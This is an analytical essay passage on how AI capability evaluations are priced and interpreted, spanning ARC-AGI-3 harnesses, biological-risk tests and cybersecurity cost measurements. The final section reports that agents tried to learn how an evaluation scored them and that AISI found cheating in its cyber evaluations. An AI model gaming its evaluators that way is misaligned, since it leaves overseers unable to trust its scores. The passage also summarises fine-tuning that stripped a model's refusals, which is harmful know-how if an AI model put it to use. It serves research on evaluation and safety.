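Frieder, whose ARC-AGI-2 entry scored 87.22%, also entered this track and reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the conversation has grown too long to keep. The model doesn't train on the test games, so everything it learns about them is in the conversation or the files.

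The entry had nine hours on a single graphics card, which would cost $18 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run in the standard harness cost $26,098. As with ARC-AGI-2, most of the cost came before the run. Frieder compressed a 176-billion-parameter model to fit the card, trained a second model to speed up the first model's output, and used reinforcement learning on recordings of the agent.

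The whole entry would count as domain-specific under ARC Prize's original categories, but a fair amount of it could be useful elsewhere. It runs on Codex, OpenAI's software for programming agents, which was not made for games. Keeping a list of confirmed and rejected ideas is good practice in any investigation. The reinforcement learning is more likely to be specific to the test.

The foundation, too, seems to have softened its view of harnesses. In April, its paper used the Duke harness as evidence that engineered harnesses are not a useful way to measure progress. In December, according to Faisal, Alexis Fox and colleagues, the Duke group, won first place in the competition's paper track for giving a model a complete history of what it has seen and done and letting it search that history with code.

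### Harnesses that models write themselves

ARC Prize objected to harnesses mainly because they contain human ingenuity. In several systems from 2026, the model itself does much of the work that people would otherwise put into the harness.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness called Schema. The model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and corrects the program when they are wrong. It then plans its moves inside the program. The scoring favors this approach because moves in the model's own copy of the game are not counted. Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

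Sol's results give a rough idea of how much each kind of help adds. On the same public games, it scored 13.3% in the official software, 38.3% with OpenAI's two general settings and 95.35% with Schema. The general settings account for 25 points of the 82-point gain, and Schema's purpose-built procedure accounts for the other 57. The 95.35% is slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues used a higher effort setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, while human testers had one attempt. Any designer can also study the public games, so the 99% is weak evidence of how Schema would do on the hidden ones.

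Other systems leave more to the model. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that stores memories, writes reusable skills, delegates work to copies of itself and revises its own prompt as it plays. In earlier tests on Pokémon games, it made substantial progress despite starting with no memories or hand-made tools. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%, and presents AVO as a general-purpose design for long tasks.

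Whether such tools count as narrow preparation depends on when the model makes them. If a system starts with nothing and writes a program for a hidden game, the system is general even if the program only works for that game. Cartman's team did something similar in Amazon's contest with a procedure for learning any new product in minutes, though people did part of the work. If the model instead spends weeks improving its harness on the public games and then uses it on the test, it has prepared for the domain as an engineer would. The ability behind a high score could still fail to carry over to anything else, even though the harness contains little human ingenuity.

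Preparation of the second kind has become fairly cheap. Astra cost $342 a game in September. At that rate, one round of play through the 25 public games costs about $8,550, and ten rounds of revision cost $85,500, about an eighth of the $700,000 grand prize. A company that wants to announce a record score could easily afford that, though it would be a serious expense for a hobbyist. With an open model on a rented graphics card, a round might cost tens of dollars.

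The competition entries suggest that preparation can carry over to hidden games, since open models on one card scored above 70% there, while a frontier model had scored 7.8% in the standard harness in July. The hidden games were different in kind, but this evidently did not stop builders from preparing for the domain. Nobody has yet shown how much the same preparation would help in a different domain. A fairly direct test would be to run one of these harnesses unchanged on office work or a laboratory problem, with and without the parts that its designers or the model developed on the games.

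ARC Prize's defence is to replace the test about once a year. According to Faisal, the organisation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

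## Biological-risk tests: when a narrow solution is itself the danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. AI companies usually run these evaluations before releasing a model, and the results affect whether they release it, who may use it and which safeguards they add. Anthropic, for instance, offers one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos, which has looser ones.

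Chollet wanted his puzzles to rule out both shortcuts and special-purpose systems. An evaluator of biological risk needs to rule out only shortcuts. A high score on a virology quiz is no sign of danger if the model memorized the answers, but a system that really can do the harmful task is dangerous even if it can do nothing else.

### What an attacker can afford

An attacker will use whichever solution takes fewer resources, whether it is general or narrow. The evaluator therefore has to ask whether an attacker has enough resources for that solution, and whether the new model has reduced the amount needed. The usual cost argument instead compares the resources that the general and narrow solutions require.

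Suppose the cheapest route to some harm costs $5 million without a new model and $800,000 with it. An attacker with $1 million couldn't afford it before and now can. An attacker with $500,000 still can't, and one with $10 million could have done it anyway. This is true whether the attacker spends the $800,000 adapting a general model or building a single-use tool.

A similar question arose about spammers and CAPTCHAs. A spammer gives up when the costs exceed the profits, but someone who wants to cause mass harm may not be looking for a profit, in which case they are limited only by the resources they have.

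Companies usually describe the attacker by skill rather than budget, perhaps because someone planning an attack can't openly hire a virologist. Under OpenAI's policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

### False alarms and false reassurance

Evaluators can't run the real task, because that would mean making a weapon, so they use proxy tests such as written questions or harmless laboratory work. These tests can raise a false alarm if a model passes but couldn't help with the real task. They can also give false reassurance if the model could help but the evaluators did too little elicitation, the work of drawing out its best performance, to find out.

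A false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards that burden ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change to a system that had been switching people to a weaker model, sometimes when they asked about their own lab results or symptoms. In the company's tests, the change cut these switches by about 85%. The safeguards may well have been justified, but the episode shows how a false alarm could affect users.

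People could die if a test wrongly suggests that a model is safe. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless safeguard, and the safeguard works, a company should add it once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. Companies have followed a similar rule. According to the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released that model in 2025 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people acquire biological weapons. The developer therefore has to show that a system lacks an ability, rather than that it has one, as in an ordinary capability test.

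ARC Prize worried that a purpose-built harness would inflate a model's score, but evaluators testing for dangerous abilities should build the best harness they can, since an attacker might do the same.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further. OpenAI can't monitor what people do with their copies or take them back. Testing only the released version would have missed much of the risk, so the company's researchers first tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

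They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and has a computing budget of, say, seven figures in US dollars, but who couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Like the ARC competitors who started from free models, this attacker would pay only for the adaptation.

The researchers rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused, which took little effort and didn't reduce its other abilities. They also trained it to do biology tasks while searching the web. This training used public and private sets of questions and the company's own reinforcement-learning software.

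A model's refusals can give false reassurance about what it knows. The released model scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored higher than the human experts, whose baseline was about 20%, so the zero was a badly misleading measure of its knowledge. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, which are probably the easiest parts of the procedure to copy.

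Other abilities were harder to add. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made extra training data to address that weakness. Having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer didn't help either.

One of these tests, TroubleshootingBench, was built to prevent shortcuts. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used that couldn't be found online, then described what would happen if a step went wrong. The final set has 52 procedures with three questions each, and 12 experts supplied the human baseline. Like a private puzzle set, the test makes a false alarm from memorized answers less likely.

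To decide whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss was dangerous, Wallace and colleagues compared it with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. Apart from one newer agent, o3 was OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four more tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so it put gpt-oss below High too. The company's safety advisory group agreed, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

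A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat that agent as High and turn on the associated safeguards. It could do this because the agent runs on OpenAI's computers, but it did not have that option for a model that people would run on their own.

The researchers also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. On SecureBio's tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk. They hadn't fine-tuned the other open models, and doing so might have closed the gap. They also warned that a series of releases could each look harmless compared with the last and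 still add up to a dangerous ability.

This is a much better estimate of the worst case than a test of the released model would have been. Its main weakness is the training data, which Wallace and colleagues describe as small in scale, with gaps in the skills it covered. More computing power can't make up for missing examples. Their harness was also simple. An attacker with less computing power but better data might have gone further. But few attackers have OpenAI's training software, and the researchers note that assembling some of the datasets took more expertise than a novice would have.

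The judgement also concerned one model in 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued, even small open models might eventually reach High.

### Written questions and wet hands

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025, is one of the most widely used proxies. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that each question gives an experimental scenario, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The designers chose to test knowledge that matters in a laboratory and is hard to find by searching the web. Of the 279 questions, 172 need an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so a model that reads only text can attempt 107.

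Experts averaged 22.1% on the VCT, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58% for that model. Small differences between models mean little, though. When Anthropic updated its test software, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

A high score shows that a model can answer hard questions written by an expert. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe the problem, judge whether the model's answer makes sense and then carry it out by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices with all of these steps.

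The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including videos, but only one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

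| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as the researchers assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks, as experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, one of the three, actual | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Across all participants, no difference on an individual task was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came close to significance, and it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% with models, 62.5% without).

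So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to 12.3%. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit but poor evidence that the models gave no benefit.

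The study does show that a model can outscore experts on a written test without turning the novices who use it into experts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show careful technique. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models also gave many wrong answers in a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA. People with models ordered their materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. An alarm based on written scores would have at least exaggerated the danger from novices working alone with mid-2025 models.

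The trial could also falsely reassure anyone who reads it as a limit on what the models could do. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. The models they tested are also well over a year old.

Trials like this are too slow and expensive to run for every release. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours across all participants. At an assumed $20 an hour, their time alone would cost about $450,000. By the time the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, companies had released newer models. Companies keep using written tests, despite knowing their limits, because these tests are much cheaper and produce results before a release.

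These tests are more useful for ruling out a danger than for confirming it. If a model can't answer expert-level questions even after serious elicitation, it is unlikely to replace an expert. Once it passes, a higher score adds little information. Even a low score isn't fully reassuring, because a novice may benefit most from help with the basics. In the trial, the clearest gain was in growing cells, where people got usable step-by-step instructions.

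### Models that know only biology

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. They can't hold a conversation, plan a project or explain how to use equipment, and would fail any test of general intelligence. They could still add to biological risk if they do one difficult job that otherwise takes rare expertise.

Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with one of them, ESM-2, a protein language model that learns patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, and Mythos 5.1 had to predict which would assemble properly. Working only from its general knowledge, it predicted better than ESM-2 did when applied in a simple way.

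In the usual cost argument, this result would be evidence that the specialised model is no longer needed. Here the evidence is weaker, because Anthropic compared its model with a "naive" use of ESM-2. Narrow models can be under-elicited too, and an expert who adapted ESM-2 to the task might have got better results, just as OpenAI got more out of gpt-oss by training it.

The more worrying possibility is that an attacker would use a general model and a specialised tool together. Anthropic also ran versions of the test in which Mythos 5.1 could use ESM-2, or could train its own protein model from public data on a single graphics processor. A general model that can operate or build specialised tools doesn't need every ability itself, just as the general CAPTCHA solver could rely on a detector it had trained.

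Combining a general model with specialised biology tools could remove the obstacle that stops the general model alone. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, that make fewer of the sequence errors that held back their participants. An evaluator who tests a general model without such tools may underestimate it. But predicting a property of a harmless virus's shell is far short of making a weapon, and Anthropic calls success on the task necessary but insufficient for more complex design work. The test doesn't measure how much a specialised model would add to a real attack.

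### Where Anthropic draws its lines

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. Replacing a world-leading specialist sounds harder than assisting a team that already has experts, but the new wording is also easier to test.

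The CB-1 threshold concerns attackers who lack most of the relevant skills, while CB-2 concerns attackers who have money and competent staff but lack one or two people with rare skills. There is some evidence that the second kind exists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development.

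For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic combined automated tests with work by human experts. It ran many of these tests on a version without safety training, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Even that version sometimes refused or did poorly.

The automated tests had small time and token budgets. In one, the model analysed data about unfamiliar RNA sequences and designed better ones, with two hours of tool use and a million tokens for each attempt. The 57 people who took the same test were given two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 scored above their 90th percentile at prediction and above their 75th at design. In another version, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. The larger budget and the reports evidently still helped, though the test doesn't separate their effects.

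Two million tokens cost at most $80 at the price of the later Mythos 5.2, which is $40 per million output tokens. Eight attempts would cost up to $640, plus the computer time. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined, with at least $1 million, could pay for the tokens in 12,500 attempts. Most of those attempts might add nothing, like the repeated answers in OpenAI's study. Still, a test with a budget chosen for a fair comparison with a human job candidate doesn't measure what a determined group could achieve.

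Another automated test measures whether a model can get around the checks that DNA manufacturers make on orders. Software grades the designs, and Anthropic acknowledges that the software may fail approaches that would work and pass ones that would be biologically useless. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

The judgement therefore depends heavily on people. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1's help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert a meaningful amount of time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. In a separate exercise, five PhD biologists each worked with an expert in AI models on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best general microbiologist's team beat one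 of the plant-disease specialists' teams on every measure.

That last result looks like evidence for CB-2, since the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise, but Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 didn't cross the threshold. The model rarely produced new ideas, tended to offer the same design however people prompted it, presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them and sometimes misreported the findings of earlier studies. A user needed expertise to catch these mistakes, so the model couldn't replace the expert. This reasoning is sensible, but it depends on reviewers' descriptions of the model's weaknesses, and no published score would have required a different decision.

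Three weeks later, Anthropic classed Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, the same verdict it had reached on Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic had called the CB-2 decision much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The company gave Mythos 5 and its successors stricter protections than it had previously required for CB-1 alone, and later extended them to Opus 5.5. Anthropic is in effect treating CB-2 as a range and acting before a model reaches it.

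### Ten steps and one bottleneck

There is a good argument that generality still matters. Causing mass harm with biology takes many different steps, including planning, getting materials and laboratory work, and a tool that helps with one leaves the rest as hard as before. Anthropic designs its evaluations around long tasks with many bottlenecks for this reason. If the argument is right, a narrow system is rarely a serious danger by itself, and a test for general ability is also a fairly good test for risk.

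When a project has many steps that a novice could fail, help with all of them can raise the chance of success much more than a tool that solves one. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all ten is about 0.1%. A narrow tool that makes one step certain raises this to only 0.2%, while a general assistant that raises every step to 80% brings it to about 11%. The novice trial is consistent with this, since more than two-thirds of the people with models grew cells but only about one in twenty completed all three core tasks.

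The cybersecurity results in OpenAI's study also support this argument. Specialised training barely improved gpt-oss, and most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on good approaches too early.

But the arithmetic is different for an expert team. Suppose the team has a 95% chance at each of nine steps and a 1% chance at the tenth, which gives it a 0.6% chance overall. A narrow tool that raises the tenth step to 50% increases the overall chance to 32%, fifty times as much. General help with the nine easy steps would be nearly worthless to this team. These figures are only illustrations, because the steps in a real project aren't independent and people can retry the ones that fail. Even so, an evaluator needs to ask what a narrow system's likely users lack before dismissing it.

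Generality also affects the price. An attacker who needs help with ten steps could in principle find ten narrow tools, or hire people for some of the work, as spammers did. A general model covers part of every step for the cost of using it, and can help to choose and run specialised tools for the rest. A modest form of the cost argument therefore applies here. The cheapest route for an attacker who lacks many skills probably includes a general model, though a team that lacks only one skill may never need it.

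The expert team example also shows how tests could fail to give warning. When the tool improves the tenth step, the team's average success rate across the ten steps rises only from about 86% to 90%, but its chance of completing the project rises fiftyfold. An evaluator who looked only at the average would see a small gain, similar to those from one model to the next.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's November decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either, but has a similar worry about the company's method. In exercises with that model, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have completed their task in 16 hours without it, yet no plan for the biological scenario has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz wants to know what higher number would have met the threshold. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models'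 weaknesses, and he isn't convinced that these tests will reveal it beforehand.

More frequent tests with people would help, but they are hard to scale. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out how much the CB-2 decision depends on such tests, and notes that the newest automated test for that threshold dated from May 2026. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the existing thresholds, based on how many bottlenecks a model removes. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests how an evaluator might count them. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 stages and found that a larger share of the people with models had completed 21 of them, even though slightly fewer finished the core sequence. Counting stages this way would detect partial help that a final pass rate misses, if the evaluator has listed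 the right bottlenecks.

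## Cybersecurity tests measured in dollars and tokens

Evaluators can test hacking ability on something close to the real task, whereas evaluators of biological risk rely on proxy tests. For example, a model can attack a copy of a company's network without harming anyone. Software can often confirm a success at once, because a program either crashes or keeps running. Evaluators can therefore report what each success cost.

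Such a price is useful because attackers and defenders both have budgets. Software companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and these payments, called bug bounties, range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to DARPA. A thief can compare the cost of a break-in with the value of the data, much as spammers compared the price of CAPTCHA answers with their income. As in biology, even a narrow tool is dangerous if it can do the harm, so evaluators want to know the cheapest way to cause that harm by any method.

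Published prices for recent results range from about $50 to about $100,000, but they measure quite different things.

### $152 a task

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the August 2025 final, which Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*. The organizers prepared versions of 24 real software projects containing 63 known flaws, most of which they had written by hand so that models could not have seen them in training. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for commercial language models.

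All seven systems were purpose-built, but they relied on general language models, which they combined with fuzzing, an established technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Different teams used the language models to suggest inputs, look for suspicious code or write repairs. A system earned up to two points for proving a flaw with an input that triggered it, and up to six for a repair.

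Together the teams found 54 of the 63 flaws and repaired 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* by ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the contest. They also found real flaws that the organizers didn't know about. ARPA-H counted 18 of these at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams repaired 12. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task.

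The $152 figure is a run cost, and it is hard to reproduce. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* describes it as the cost of each successful task, which could be a proof, a repair, a correct verdict on a bug report or a bundle linking these. It puts total spending at $359,000, which would cover about 2,360 successes at $152 each. But the submission figures in Zhang and colleagues imply only about 430 accepted submissions, excluding duplicates, or about $835 each. Duplicates may explain the difference, since one system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

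A software maintainer mainly wants repairs, which cost more. Dividing each team's spending by its accepted repairs gives the following.

| Team | Spending in the final | Accepted proofs | Accepted repairs | Spending per repair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 43 | 31 | $3,330 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 28 | 19 | $2,080 | 219.4 |
| Theori | $31,800 | 34 | 20 | $1,590 | 210.7 |
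| Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 28 | 14 | $5,390 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | 28 | 11 | $5,250 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 41 | 3 | $13,270 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta won easily but spent twice as much per repair as Theori, which came third. Much of Team Atlanta's lead came from running after other systems had stopped. The $13,270 for 42-b3yond-6ug is mostly due to a bug in the software that submitted its repairs. These prices therefore depend on how reliably a system runs as well as how well it finds and repairs flaws.

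None of these figures includes the cost of development. DARPA (2024) offered $29.5 million in prizes over the whole contest, about 82 times what the teams spent in the final, and gave the finalists another year to improve their systems after the semifinal. According to Axios, four AI companies also each gave participants more than $1 million in model credits. The prizes don't measure what the teams spent on development, but they are a better guide than $152 to the cost of getting such systems built.

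Using the systems after the contest spreads that cost over more flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, under a bonus scheme worth up to $1.4 million. The systems evidently worked outside the contest, though on the same kind of task.

### A $3.62 repair and the people who checked it

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the contest ordinary tools could do. A standard fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, a general programming agent, repaired 33 of them for $119.53 in model fees, or $3.62 each. A simple agent built for security repairs fixed 31 for $221.69. But the contest systems proved 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed and made 16 repairs that neither agent managed.

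So for about half the repairs, a general agent was at least as good as a simple specialized one, and cheaper. But the $3.62 doesn't include the cost of finding the flaws, because the researchers gave both agents an input that triggered each one. It also leaves out the cost of having people check the results. Claude Code produced repairs that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, and human reviewers rejected its repairs for 20 of those.

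The review took two person-weeks, or 80 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost $8,000, which is 23 times the two agents' combined model fees. Software can check whether an input still crashes a program, but it can't easily check whether the program still does everything it should. The cost reported for breaking software is therefore usually easier to trust than the cost reported for repairing it.

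### What a token limit hides

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks for them to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, the hardest of these networks so far. It has stronger security than an earlier network called The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

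GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in a row suggest a true success rate above about 78%, at 95% confidence. The average run may have cost more than $50. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Against a defended network, the price could be much higher. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

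Results like these depend on how long testers let a model work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which the institute and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

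With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Repetition makes testing expensive, since trying 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000.

Token limits also affect long tasks most. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have had zero completions, however capable it was.

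The same limits distort estimates of progress. AISI estimates the length of the security tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human. For the leading models of mid-2026, this was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on two simulated networks, found no budget at which performance levelled off.

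Extra tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, every model AISI tried stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI thinks larger budgets help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Security results are easy to price because they are easy to check, which also makes their prices especially sensitive to the limits testers set.

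The cost of a token limit, and what a model can do within it, depend on the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that successful runs cost substantially less with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that leading open models are much cheaper to run than closed ones. They match the level closed models reached four to seven months earlier, so a price based on the best closed model can be out of date within half a year.

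### A $1,000 limit and a $5,000 attack

Suppose a model needs $5,000 of computing to break into a certain network, and the data inside are worth $100,000 to a thief. A tester makes ten attempts, spending up to $1,000 on each. Every attempt stops a fifth of the way through, so the model scores zero out of ten. The tester has spent $10,000, twice what one success requires, and a hundred more attempts with the same limit would also fail. A thief who spends $5,000 on a single attempt makes $95,000.

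The attack can be worth trying even if it usually fails. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If one full-length attempt in ten succeeds, the cost per success is $50,000, and the thief still makes an average profit of $50,000 per success. The thief breaks even when one attempt in twenty succeeds.

Ruling out an attack like that would be expensive. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, a tester needs 59 full-length attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Those attempts would cost $295,000, almost three times the value of the data. A tester with less money has to estimate the result from shorter runs, and AISI is developing methods for this.

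AISI found that cost per success is high when the token budget is too small for most runs to finish, falls as the budget grows, and then rises again. Beyond a certain point, extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is the most useful single figure, because a sensible attacker would choose a budget close to the one that produces it.

### Sixty hours and $100,000

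HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a US government process to choose new standards. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and the model use cost about $100,000.

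The expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended security. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's designers withdrew it. Nobody was using it yet, so no existing system was at risk.

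The $100,000 Anthropic spent running the model was a one-time cost of developing the attack. Anyone can now use the published method for the price of the computing, which can be very low. For example, once researchers knew how to break SIKE, a candidate in an earlier round of the same standards effort, doing so took an hour on a laptop.

That figure also covers only one success. Anthropic reports other results, including improvements of less than tenfold on three further algorithms, but doesn't say how many searches found nothing. If it had searched ten schemes at $100,000 each and seriously weakened two, the average cost per success would be $500,000. A company deciding whether to check its own encryption this way would need to know that average.

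HAWK's case required little human labour. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The attack was also easy to check, because it can be run from start to finish to see whether it recovers the key.

In the same post, Anthropic describes a result that took far more labour to check. Mythos Preview improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, again for about $100,000. The model found the improvement in about a week, and the researchers then spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check it and writing it up. At an assumed $100 an hour, 300 hours would add $30,000 to the price.

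The researcher on the AES project also had to encourage the model to try. It first answered that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and it began to produce new ideas only after the researcher sent a few short messages, which cost almost nothing. A tester who accepted the first answer would have concluded that the model lacked the ability, however large the budget.

We can't tell from the price whether the general route was cheaper without knowing what it would have cost human specialists to find the same weakness. Several had looked for two years without finding it, and nobody has published what their time cost.

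### The scorer as the cheapest target

All these prices are valid only if the successes are real. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated one security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents tried to learn how the evaluation scored them. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

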